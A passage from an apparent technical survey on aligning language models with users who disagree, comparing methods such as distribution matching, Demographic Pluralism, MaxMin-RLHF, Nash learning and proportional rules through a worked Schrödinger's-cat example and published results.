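Developers can also avoid the problem by letting ordinary software make the random choice. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that powerful models can turn random numbers they are given into draws from a target distribution, although they sample poorly on their own. In the Schrödinger example, the model could estimate that 60% of users want a short answer. A program would then draw a random number between 0 and 1 and ask the model for a short explanation if the number is below 0.6 and a detailed one otherwise. The proportions of short and detailed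 answers would be as accurate as the estimate, but someone has to list the kinds of answer beforehand.

### Predicting a population by combining groups

Where no survey exists, a developer can ask models to predict the views of separate groups and combine the predictions. Modular Pluralism, a method from 2024, fine-tunes several language models, each on text from a different community, and averages the answer distributions they predict. In the test by Suh and colleagues, it had a Wasserstein distance of 0.285 on OpinionQA, worse than the 0.178 from giving every answer an equal share. They note that its developers had originally judged it on a different goal, identifying the most popular answer.

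Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, replaced the communities with demographic groups and allowed for disagreement within each. For a given question and country, the method works in three steps:

1. A language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question, in addition to age and gender. The method forms groups from these characteristics, estimates their sizes from public statistics and drops implausible combinations.
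2. A language model invents a typical person for each group, then several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
3. A language model predicts a distribution of answers from each perspective. The method averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested four models on about 2,100 questions from international surveys covering 131 countries. Across the full set and a subset on health and the environment, the Jensen-Shannon distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism. For Qwen3-14B on the full set, for instance, it was 0.276, compared with 0.337 with Modular Pluralism.

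Part of this gain may come from how Wu and colleagues read the predictions. They used a temperature of 0.1, which turns a 60/40 prediction into about 98/2, and cut off the least likely answers, which would remove the remaining 2%. A single prediction then puts almost all its probability on one option, and only averaging over many predictions restores the spread. When they used one perspective per group instead of several, the distance rose from 0.211 to 0.314 in one test. This could mean that disagreement within groups matters, as they conclude, or that the average included fewer of these sharpened predictions.

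They also compared Demographic Pluralism with fine-tuning on real answers to 730 of the questions. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B gave the best result of all, 0.217, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism (lower is better). Demographic Pluralism did better with the other three models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.539, much worse than the 0.394 from simply asking the model to answer as someone from the country, so that training setup didn't suit every model.

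Giving all groups equal weight worked slightly better than weighting them by size. Wu and colleagues found that predictions for larger groups had larger errors, which size weighting amplifies. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that equal weights make the result depend on how the developer draws the groups. If the Schrödinger users form one group that wants short answers and one that wants detail, equal weighting predicts a 50/50 split. If the developer divides the second group into students and teachers, the predicted share for short answers falls to 33%.

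### From survey options to full responses

All the multiple-choice results rely on a fixed list of options, which chatbots don't have. When a question has five options, the model's probabilities for the five letters give the whole distribution. An open question has far more possible responses, and two people rarely write the same one, so someone must decide which texts count as the same answer before measuring how common each answer is.

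Even answers of a few words are difficult to predict and score. For *Family Feud*, Jo had the model write 100 answers to each question and used a small language model to group those with similar meanings, such as "umbrella" and "parasol". Fine-tuning reduced the average total variation on test questions by only 0.07, to 0.67. For 20% of the test questions, none of the model's answers matched any that people had given, down from about 30% before fine-tuning. A different similarity threshold would have changed the groups and therefore the scores.

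Longer texts can be grouped in more ways. Suppose half of the Schrödinger users want plain language and half want technical language, regardless of the length they prefer. A chatbot gives 60% of users a short, plain explanation and 40% a detailed, technical one. The total variation distance between the chatbot's responses and what users want is 0 if the developer groups responses by length, 0.1 if by language, and 0.5 if by both. *Calibrated?* (2026), which groups open-ended medical answers by their clinical meaning, acknowledges that several groupings can be equally valid.

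Researchers have partly avoided the problem. Meister and colleagues left long responses out of their benchmark, partly because models refuse some controversial questions and because automatic scoring of free text is costly and can be biased. *PHORECAST* (2025), which predicts how people respond to public health messages, scores free text by its similarity in meaning to a real person's response and by how easily a classifier can tell the two apart. These scores don't require fixed categories, but they don't measure what share of people gave each answer.

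Training on survey options may not affect longer responses. Jo trained a model on OpinionQA, then collected 100 free-form responses to each of eight prompts, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no difference from the original model's responses. A chatbot could therefore choose "short" 60% of the time when asked which explanation people want, and still write the same kind of explanation for everyone. To change that, the developer would need to train on complete responses, grouped by kind, with a measured share for each group.

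### Accurate totals and inaccurate groups

Suh and colleagues trained on each group's answers, which penalises errors that would cancel out in the total for the whole population. Where data existed, Wu and colleagues compared their predictions for each combination of characteristics with the answers of real people who had that combination. The average Jensen-Shannon distance was 0.267 for these groups and 0.211 for whole countries, so the method was somewhat less accurate for particular groups than the national figures suggested.

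Describing a group in the prompt can also produce stereotypes. Meister and colleagues asked models to predict how likely Democrats were to read various books. On average, the models predicted that 25% would be very likely to read a given book and 13% very unlikely, but the real figures were 12% and 33%. The error was much smaller when the prompt included the group's actual answers to five similar questions. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also testing models on questions that different groups answer alike, because a model that predicts differences there is relying on stereotypes.

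Demographic Pluralism carries a similar risk at each step, because a language model chooses the relevant characteristics, discards groups it rates as implausible and writes the perspectives. Wu and colleagues warn that the filter may remove real minorities. For example, it could exclude people with an uncommon combination of religion and ethnicity before the model writes any perspectives.

A model can match the share of people who choose each answer to every question and still misrepresent which answers the same person would give. Suppose that everyone who wants a short explanation of Schrödinger's cat also wants short recipes, that everyone else wants both in detail, and that the split is 60/40. A model that simulates users by answering each question separately could match the shares for both questions, but 48% of its simulated users would want one short and the other detailed, which no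 real user wants. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found a related problem when language models answered surveys in the role of particular people. Information about each person improved the match to the overall distribution of answers, but the simulated answers varied less than 70% as much as the real ones, and people who had answered alike often didn't in the simulation.

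## Randomising between answers for fairness across groups

A chatbot whose answers match the population's overall preferences can still serve one group badly. To prevent this, a developer can make the training objective depend on how well each group fares. The best policy may then choose at random between different answers to the same prompt, so that no group always loses. Researchers have proposed several rules for setting the probabilities, and some of them give no probability to the answers a minority prefers.

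### Fairness before and after the draw

Suppose the chatbot can explain Schrödinger's cat only with the short answer A or the detailed answer B, and the developer cares most about the worse-off group. Let $s_g(y)$ be the score that group $g$ gives response $y$. The developer could take each response's lowest group score, then average over the policy's outputs:

$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\, \min_g s_g(y)$$

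A's lowest score is 2 and B's is 3. This objective is a plain average of per-response scores, so a single response is optimal and everyone gets B. Or the developer could average each group's scores over the policy's outputs, then maximise the lowest group average:

$$\max_\pi \min_g \sum_y \pi(y)\, s_g(y)$$

If the policy gives A with probability $p$, short-answer users average $9p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 6p$, and detail users average $2p + 9(1-p) = 9 - 7p$. Raising $p$ helps short-answer users and hurts detail users, so the lower of the two averages is highest when they are equal, at $p = 6/13$ (about 46%), where both are about 5.77.

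Once the medium answer C is available, it is the best choice under both objectives, because everyone scores it 6. Randomising is useful only when the compromise scores lower than that. If everyone scored C at 5, it would still be best under the objective that takes the minimum first, but the mixture of A and B would be best under the one that averages first.

Economists have long disagreed about the fairness of such lotteries. In 1955 John Harsanyi argued that society should value a lottery at the average value of its outcomes and should respect preferences that everyone shares. From assumptions of this kind he derived that society should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967, using a case where only one of two people can receive a benefit. If it makes no difference to society which of them gets it, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that tossing a coin is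 no better than giving it to one of them. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

Each max-min objective violates one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Taking the minimum before averaging values a lottery as he proposed, but it can override a unanimous preference. When C scores 5, it gives everyone C, although both groups would expect 5.77 from the lottery. Averaging first respects that preference, but it rates the lottery above any of its outcomes, as Diamond did. If a weighted sum of the groups' scores replaced the minimum, the order would make no difference.

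The lottery looks less fair after the draw. About 46% of detail users get an answer they score 2, and 54% of short-answer users get one they score 3. A developer who wants every individual to avoid a poor answer has reason to prefer C, even if it scores only 5.

A chatbot also differs from Diamond's case because it makes a separate draw for each request, so over many requests each group's actual average will be close to 5.77. The objective would have the same value if the developer tossed a weighted coin once and sent everybody the winning answer, although one group would then be badly served every time.

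### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained language models with the version that averages first:

$$\max_\pi \left\{\min_g \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}$$

Here $r_g$ is a separate reward model for group $g$. The developer has to know which comparisons came from the same annotator and how many groups to look for, but not who belongs to which group. The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the models stop changing.

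At each step of policy training, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. In the example without C, a policy that gives A 60% of the time has an average reward of 4.8 for detail users and 6.6 for short-answer users, so the update makes B more likely. If A's share falls below 46%, short-answer users become the worse-off group and the next update makes A more likely. The finished policy needs no information about the user.

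The objective does not depend on group sizes. If only 5% of users wanted detail, the best mixture of A and B would still give A 46% of the time, and the mean score across all users would be 5.77, compared with 8.65 if the model always gave A.

It also requires rewards that are comparable between groups, which pairwise choices cannot provide. Adding 2 to every score that detail users give would change none of their choices, but it would raise A's best share from 46% to 62%, because detail users would appear better off. A developer who learns each group's rewards from comparisons therefore has to choose a zero point for each group's scale, and that choice affects who gets help.

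Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2, a small early language model, on film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted concise ones. Training on a single reward made the reviews positive but longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training made them positive and concise. Because one review can satisfy both groups, this experiment didn't test whether a policy can learn to randomise.

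In a larger experiment with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences. The researchers varied the ratio of the groups, trained a single reward model on each mix, and used that reward model to train a policy. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the original model's according to each group's preferences. The table gives the results for one of three pairs of groups.

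| Training | Reward accuracy: larger group | Reward accuracy: smaller group | Win rate: larger group | Win rate: smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

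When the majority outnumbered the minority 10:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin toss, and the minority liked the trained policy less than the original model. The max-min policy improved the answers for both groups. But it learned from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. In that comparison, its advantage across the three pairs of groups was 1 to 2 points for one group and 2 to 8 for the other. The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 7 points.

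### Letting policies compete for votes

Nash learning from human feedback is the game, described earlier, in which two policies compete for people's votes. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The reward during training is a preference model's prediction of how likely people are to prefer the policy's response to its opponent's. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the original one.

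*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a KL penalty this objective leads to a voting rule called a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the options that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. If one option beats every other in a majority vote (a Condorcet winner), it gets all the probability.

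In the Schrödinger example, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so both rules always give A. Detail users therefore always get an answer they score 2. The order of operations is again the cause, because both rules combine everyone's votes into a single majority margin before they compare policies. The rules need no information about group membership, but the margin doesn't show that the same 40% keep losing. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if two answers are almost tied, a tiny change in support can switch the policy from always giving one to always giving the other.

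A Condorcet winner can be worse for a minority than the answer that standard RLHF favours. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 artificial comparisons. Two fifths of the simulated people ranked red first, green second and blue last, and three fifths ranked blue first, red second and green last. Standard RLHF produced red almost every time, because red has the highest average win rate. Training for a maximal lottery produced blue, the Condorcet winner, almost every time. Although Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this as a success for majority rule, it gave the minority its last choice, whereas RLHF gave the minority its first choice and the majority its second.

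In a test without green, both RLHF and the maximal lottery chose blue. Adding green made RLHF switch to red, while the maximal lottery still chose blue.

### When majorities form a cycle

Nash learning randomises when no answer beats all the others. This can't happen in the Schrödinger example, where answers differ only in length and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their preferred length, because the median person's favourite wins every majority vote. Majority votes can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only if people's preferences don't fit on one scale.

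Suppose instead that the chatbot can explain the cat with a story, a diagram or equations, and that users rank them as follows.

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Story | Diagram | Equations |
| 35% | Diagram | Equations | Story |
| 25% | Equations | Story | Diagram |

The story beats the diagram by 65% to 35%, the diagram beats the equations by 75% to 25%, and the equations beat the story by 60% to 40%. Any policy that always gave one of these answers would lose to another policy. At equilibrium, each answer must break even against the policy's mixture. For the story, its 30-point win over the diagram has to balance its 20-point loss to the equations:

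$$0.30\,\pi(\text{diagram}) = 0.20\,\pi(\text{equations})$$

For the diagram, the condition is

$$0.50\,\pi(\text{equations}) = 0.30\,\pi(\text{story})$$

The solution is to give the story 50% of the time, the diagram 20% and the equations 30%, although 40%, 35% and 25% of users, respectively, like these answers best. The diagram gets the lowest probability, despite having more supporters than the equations, because its share depends on the margin of preference between the other two answers. Ordinary reward maximisation would always give the diagram, which has the highest average win rate, at 55%.

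In a similar near-tie among three types of people, Munos and colleagues show that the Nash policy changes gradually as the mix changes, while a reward-maximising policy jumps from one answer to another. But the Nash policy also jumps when a cycle breaks. If the three groups made up 49%, 30% and 21% of users, the Nash policy would give the story 58% of the time, the diagram 2% and the equations 40%. If two percentage points of users moved from the last group to the first, the story would win every vote and the policy would always give it.

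Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained Gemma on preferences that formed a cycle across three equal groups. The maximal-lottery policy gave each colour about a third of the time. RLHF settled on green, which had no more support than the other two.

### Proportional shares from pairwise votes

Kim and colleagues wanted a policy that gives every answer a probability roughly in line with the share of people who like it best. The obvious way is to pick a random person and use their favourite, but pairwise comparisons don't reveal how many people favour each answer. They do set an upper limit. If only 40% of people prefer B to A, then at most 40% can like B best. For each answer, Kim and colleagues take the lowest such limit over all its rivals and make the answer's probability proportional to it:

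$$u_i = \min_{j\neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

The method needs neither group labels nor annotator identities. In the cycle above, the limits are 40%, 35% and 25%, so the policy reproduces the true shares exactly. In the Schrödinger example, it gives the correct 60% and 40% when A and B are the only answers. But when C is added, the limits are 60% for A and 40% each for B and C. These add up to 140%, so scaling them to 100% gives A 43% of the probability and B and C 29% each, although C is nobody's favourite.

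No answer can get less than its true share divided by the sum of the limits. Here, each group's favourite gets at least 71% of its true share. The developer can calculate this percentage from the comparisons, without knowing the true shares.

Proportionality conflicts with choosing Condorcet winners. A wins both votes, so a policy that chooses the Condorcet winner would give A all the probability and B none, even though 40% of people like B best. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from near-proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

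They also limit how much a group can gain by lying. A group with share $w$ cannot raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$, and the limit is often tighter. If detail users falsely ranked C last, C's limit would fall to zero and B's probability would rise from 29% to 40%. But they would also stop getting C, so their average score would fall from 5.14 to 4.8. The guarantee depends only on first choices, so it is the same whether a group's second choice is acceptable or terrible.

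Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They measured how often people preferred the policy's choice to a baseline (a random film, or an answer from the original model). They also measured the lowest ratio of an answer's probability to its share of supporters, where 1 is proportional and 0 means that some group's favourite never appears. For the language model, they compared the method with DPO.

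| Task | Training | Win rate | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Films | Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Films | Proportional rule | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional rule | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Answers for different levels of expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Answers for different levels of expertise | Proportional rule | 0.761 | 0.143 |
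| Answers in different styles | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |
| Answers in different styles | Proportional rule | 0.840 | 0.501 |

On the film task, the proportional rule gave every film at least about half its proportional share, but its choices were much less popular overall. On full responses, it improved proportionality only slightly for expertise and more for style, and lost less than a percentage point of win rate on each. For those two tasks, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and sorted the finished responses into groups, and Kim and colleagues say the sorting added noise. On the ten-colour task, the least represented colour still got only 9% of its proportional share.

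### Mixtures that leave everyone worse off

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one group better off without making another worse off. Some mixtures fail to meet even this minimal requirement.

| Policy in the Schrödinger example | Short-answer users | Detail users | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 100% (Nash learning) | 9.00 | 2.00 | 6.20 |
| C 100% (max-min) | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
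| A 43%, B 29%, C 29% (Kim and colleagues) | 6.43 | 5.14 | 5.91 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 6.60 | 4.80 | 5.88 |
| A 20%, C 80% | 6.60 | 5.20 | 6.04 |

Giving A 20% of the time and C 80% is better for both groups than the proportional rule. It is also better for detail users than a 60/40 mixture of A and B, and equally good for short-answer users. This is because an even draw between A and B gives short-answer users an average of 6, the same as C, but gives detail users only 5.5, which is less than C gives them. Kim and colleagues prove that their rule is Pareto-efficient in a weaker sense that concerns single answers, namely that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the rule favours it.

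*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) describes a method of searching for Pareto-optimal reward functions and policies without knowing how many groups there are or who belongs to them. It uses lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing that filters candidates through test cases in random order and keeps only those that do best on each case. Different orders favour different candidates, so some can survive because they suit a minority. In tests on simulated robots, simple grid worlds and language models, the method found sets of policies that served distinct groups better than the baselines did.

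The output is a set of policies because Pareto optimality rarely identifies one best policy. Always giving A, always giving B and always giving C are all Pareto-optimal. The developer needs either another rule, such as max-min, to choose among them, or information about the user to decide which policy should answer.

### How far preference training can fall short

Even a developer who cares only about average satisfaction can't be sure of achieving it from comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means users could end up with half the average satisfaction that was possible.

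Gölz and colleagues model each person as having a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every response. The person chooses response $a$ over response $b$ with the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(a)-u(b)))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\kappa$ measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. (They write β for $\kappa$, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) At $\kappa = 5$, a person picks the response they prefer 62% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and 99% when they differ by 1. The second gap is ten times as large but moves the probability only about four times as far from one half, so strong preferences get too little weight.

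Suppose about 20% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the remaining 80% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.1. At $\kappa = 5$, the vote between any two responses splits 50/50. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can identify the special response, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

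With unlimited data, Nash learning reaches the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person:

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is about 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$, 2.5 at $\kappa = 5$ and 5 at $\kappa = 10$. The proof uses the fact that a Nash policy at least ties with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Two straight lines bound the curved choice probability from above and below. Their slopes limit how much worse the Nash policy can be than that best policy while still tying with it.

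Without a KL limit, RLHF's worst case is at least about $\kappa$ for large $\kappa$, roughly twice the expression above, and at most the square of that expression. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all comparisons involve a popular response $c$ that the reference model almost never produces. The reward model ranks the other two responses by how well they do against $c$, so a tiny minority's strong liking for $b$ can put it above $a$, which has a far higher average utility. The policy must stay close to the reference model, so it can't shift to producing $c$ and ends up producing $b$. Nash learning avoids this failure because it compares the policies' likely answers with each other.

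These bounds describe the worst possible populations, so they don't predict the loss in a typical one. Low distortion across a population also doesn't guarantee low distortion for each group within it. In the Schrödinger example, Nash learning selects A, the response with the highest mean, so the ratio for the whole population is 1, the best possible. But A scores 2 for detail users, whose best answer would score 9, so their ratio is 4.5.

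### Extending the guarantee to each group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound for Nash learning to every group that the developer names in advance. Its policy can give different groups different mixtures of answers, so it needs data on each user's groups both in training and in use, for instance from account settings. If the chatbot were told which users wanted detail, it could give A to one group and B to the other without randomising, and everybody would score their answer 9.

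Real groups overlap and predict preferences imperfectly. A user might be a student, a parent and a physicist, and covering every combination of 10 groups could require training about a thousand separate policies. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one mixture of answers for each group and blend the mixtures of all the groups a user belongs to. Each comparison updates every group that includes the user, and the blend shifts towards mixtures that would have won more votes. The guarantee is looser for small groups because its error term is larger when fewer members take part in training.

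The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups, including parents, people who work from home and the whole sample. They simulated one comparison per person and measured satisfaction with held-out ratings. All policies had to stay fairly close to serving the coffees equally often. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group, where a value of 1 matches the best single mixture for that group. The second column comes from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 kinds of reader and rated six answers to why the sky is blue.

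| Policy | Coffee | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| Different mixtures for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, one mixture for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mixture for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Knowing the groups helped in both tests. In the coffee test, choosing at random served the worst-off group better than either method that learned one mixture for everyone. Those methods raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it for several groups. On the blue-sky question, choosing at random was the worst policy, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong, so a third of readers got a wrong answer. Brodkey and colleagues call the studies exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups partly by judgment after seeing some of the data.

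## Choosing a rule by its costs and the kind of prompt

Every rule for handling disagreement has a downside for some users. The table compares the main options in the Schrödinger example, deducting 1 point for asking the user how much detail they want.

| Policy | Mean | Short-answer users | Detail users | Lowest score a user can give | Chance that two answers to one user differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
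| Always A (short) | 6.20 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0% |
| Always C (medium) | 6.00 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 | 0% |
| A 60%, B 40% (matching) | 5.88 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 2 | 48% |
| A 46%, B 54% (equal averages) | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 2 | 50% |
| Ask first, then answer | 8.00 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8 | 0% |

Always giving A produces the highest mean possible without knowing the user, but users who want detail lose out. The majority score C 3 points lower than A, but nobody scores it below 6. The 60/40 mixture produces each group's favourite answer in proportion to the group's size, and the equalising mixture gives both groups the same average score. Asking has the highest mean and the highest minimum in the table, although short-answer users do a point better when everyone gets A. Asking only works if users know what they want and don't mind another turn.

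While everyone scores C at 6, neither mixture is attractive for a single answer, but the ranking changes as C's score falls. Below 5.88, C has a lower mean than the 60/40 mixture. Below 5.77, the equalising mixture is better than C for both groups on average, and below 4.8 the 60/40 mixture is too. But a developer who wants to spare every user a very poor answer should keep C until its score falls below 3, when always giving the detailed answer B has a higher minimum because short-answer users score it 3.

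The 60/40 mixture never has the highest mean, the highest average for the worse-off group or the highest minimum, whatever C's score. The case for matching therefore depends on proportionality and variety, which matter more for some prompts than others.

### Variety within a response and between responses

A model's output can vary within one response, which may contain several views or styles, or between responses to the same question. Giving everyone C provides neither kind of variety. A short explanation followed by a full one provides variety within the response, but every user gets the same template. Matching provides variety between responses, but each response has only one style.

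*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* measured both kinds of variety in Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. Five answers to the same question had an average vocabulary overlap of 0.17 for the pretrained model and 0.36 for the chat version. The pretrained model usually answered yes or no, while the chat version presented both sides much more often. The chat version's answers were about 11 times as long, and longer texts on one topic tend to share more words, which may explain part of the increase. However, the chat version also took more consistent positions across samples, which length alone doesn't explain.

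A risk-averse objective could further reduce variety between responses if a cautious answer like C wins on many prompts. There is little experimental evidence about this. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using CVaR to train a model increasingly on its lowest-scoring outputs. When GPT-2 completed film reviews that began very negatively, the average sentiment score was −0.44 with this method and −1.16 with ordinary RLHF. The number of distinct words divided by text length was 0.874 with this method and 0.887 with ordinary RLHF. For two-word and three-word sequences, the two methods had almost identical ratios.

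This measure detects repetition within a single text. A model that wrote the same review for everyone would score well as long as the review didn't repeat itself, so the result doesn't show whether separate responses stayed different from one another. The method also guards against low-reward outputs, not outputs that people disagree about. Tests of how a penalty on disagreement affects variety are hard to find.

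Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single policy whose risk aversion users can set at inference time. They argue that strong risk aversion suits medical and legal advice but can needlessly reduce helpfulness or diversity in casual conversation and creative writing. This argument is their reason for making the setting adjustable, not a result they measured.

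Their objective implies that an ideal policy would not lose variety at all. For each prompt, it maximises the CVaR of

$$G(y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

over the policy's own responses. At the ordinary KL-regularised optimum, $G$ is the same for every response. For example, if A and B have rewards of 6.2 and 5.4, the reference model gives each half the time and β is 1, the optimum gives A 69% of the time and $G$ is 5.88 for both. The worst tenth of responses then has the same average $G$ as all of them. Since CVaR can't exceed the mean, no other policy can do better, so the best policy is the same at every level of risk aversion. Any change in variety must come from incomplete training or from a model that can't represent the optimum. A penalty on disagreement between people works differently. It changes $r$ itself, so it can move the optimum from A to C.

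A reward that evaluates several outputs together can protect variety more directly. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) compared such a reward with one based on squared error on a number-prediction task. Training with the joint reward kept the model's entropy higher throughout, and the true value fell between the model's lowest and highest predictions more often. The task had a correct value for each prediction, so the experiment didn't test whether the method preserves differences in what people prefer.

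Some loss of variety is harmless. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that post-training reduced diversity while improving quality. On two summarisation tasks, models won 26–48% of comparisons before post-training and 83–95% after. The loss of diversity also depended on the type of reward. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 99% of their diversity when rewarded for following instructions and 88% when rewarded for code.

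Other losses are invisible to any single user. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* cites evidence that words ChatGPT often uses have become far more common in academic papers. Each author may have liked the suggested wording, even though the literature as a whole became more uniform.

### Keeping or merging conflicting ratings

Before choosing an objective, a developer has to decide whether the training data should keep each person's rating separate or merge the ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of handling the ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. People who rated the same response disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to train seven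 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO. The table gives the change in toxicity from before this training, pooled across all seven models.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

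Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging did nearly as well, even though it discards the spread of opinion, so the advantage over majority voting may come from recording how strongly people objected. If three people rate a response's toxicity at 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3, so only the average reflects the third person's objection.

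The amount of data also differed. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 toxicity ratings, while averaging gave one per response. Since raters disagreed about most responses, the unanimous set was probably much smaller, which could explain its poor result. The experiment tested each model on one deterministic answer per prompt, so it didn't measure variety between responses.

### Separating real disagreement from noise

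Keeping every rating also keeps people's mistakes. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied this problem in HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. In 43% of the test posts that divided raters, the only dispute was whether the post was hateful or offensive. The researchers suspect that people have different thresholds for calling a post hateful rather than offensive.

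To check whether raters had misread the posts, the researchers compared the words each person had highlighted to justify their label. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels on these posts, 58% had highlights that overlapped by more than half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. This makes careless reading a less likely explanation. But Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters per post they can't separate different thresholds from noise, because a 2–1 split may mean that one person misread the post.

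Three raters reveal little about whether a population really disagrees. Suppose everyone prefers one response to another, but each rater picks the wrong one by accident 10% of the time. Three raters will then split 2–1 on 27% of such pairs. If the population is really divided 60/40 and nobody makes mistakes, they will split 72% of the time and agree the other 28%. A split is therefore only modest evidence of real disagreement, and a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the population agrees. Thirty raters would separate the two cases well, with about 3 dissenters in the first and 12 in the second.

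However, even with thousands of raters, the developer can't tell a 10% error rate from a real minority of 10% without asking the same people again. Someone who dissented by accident will do so again only 10% of the time, while a member of a real minority will usually give the same answer. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that repeated judgments help separate disagreement between people from changes in one person's answers.

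In HateXplain, training on the split votes didn't improve accuracy on the posts that raters disagreed about. A classifier trained on majority labels was correct on 80% of the posts that raters agreed about and 58% of those they didn't. Training on the share of votes for each label gave the same accuracy on disputed posts, and modelling 106 raters separately lowered it to 55%. But the model of separate raters was less confident when it made errors on posts disputed between hateful and offensive (0.50, compared with 0.71 for the majority-label model), which could help a developer decide which posts a person should check. Accuracy treats one label as correct even where raters disagree, so it may undervalue a model that represents the split well.

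### Different rules for different prompts

The right rule depends on why people disagree. For each of six kinds of prompt, the table gives a suggested rule to start with and a sign that the developer has misjudged the kind of disagreement.

| Kind of prompt | Rule that usually fits | Sign of a wrong classification |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question with rater error | Give the best-supported answer every time | Well-informed dissenters keep their view after seeing the evidence |
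| Underspecified request | Ask, or answer the main interpretations | People still disagree when the request is precise |
| Matter of taste | Follow the user's preference, or offer a choice | Raters reverse their choices when asked again |
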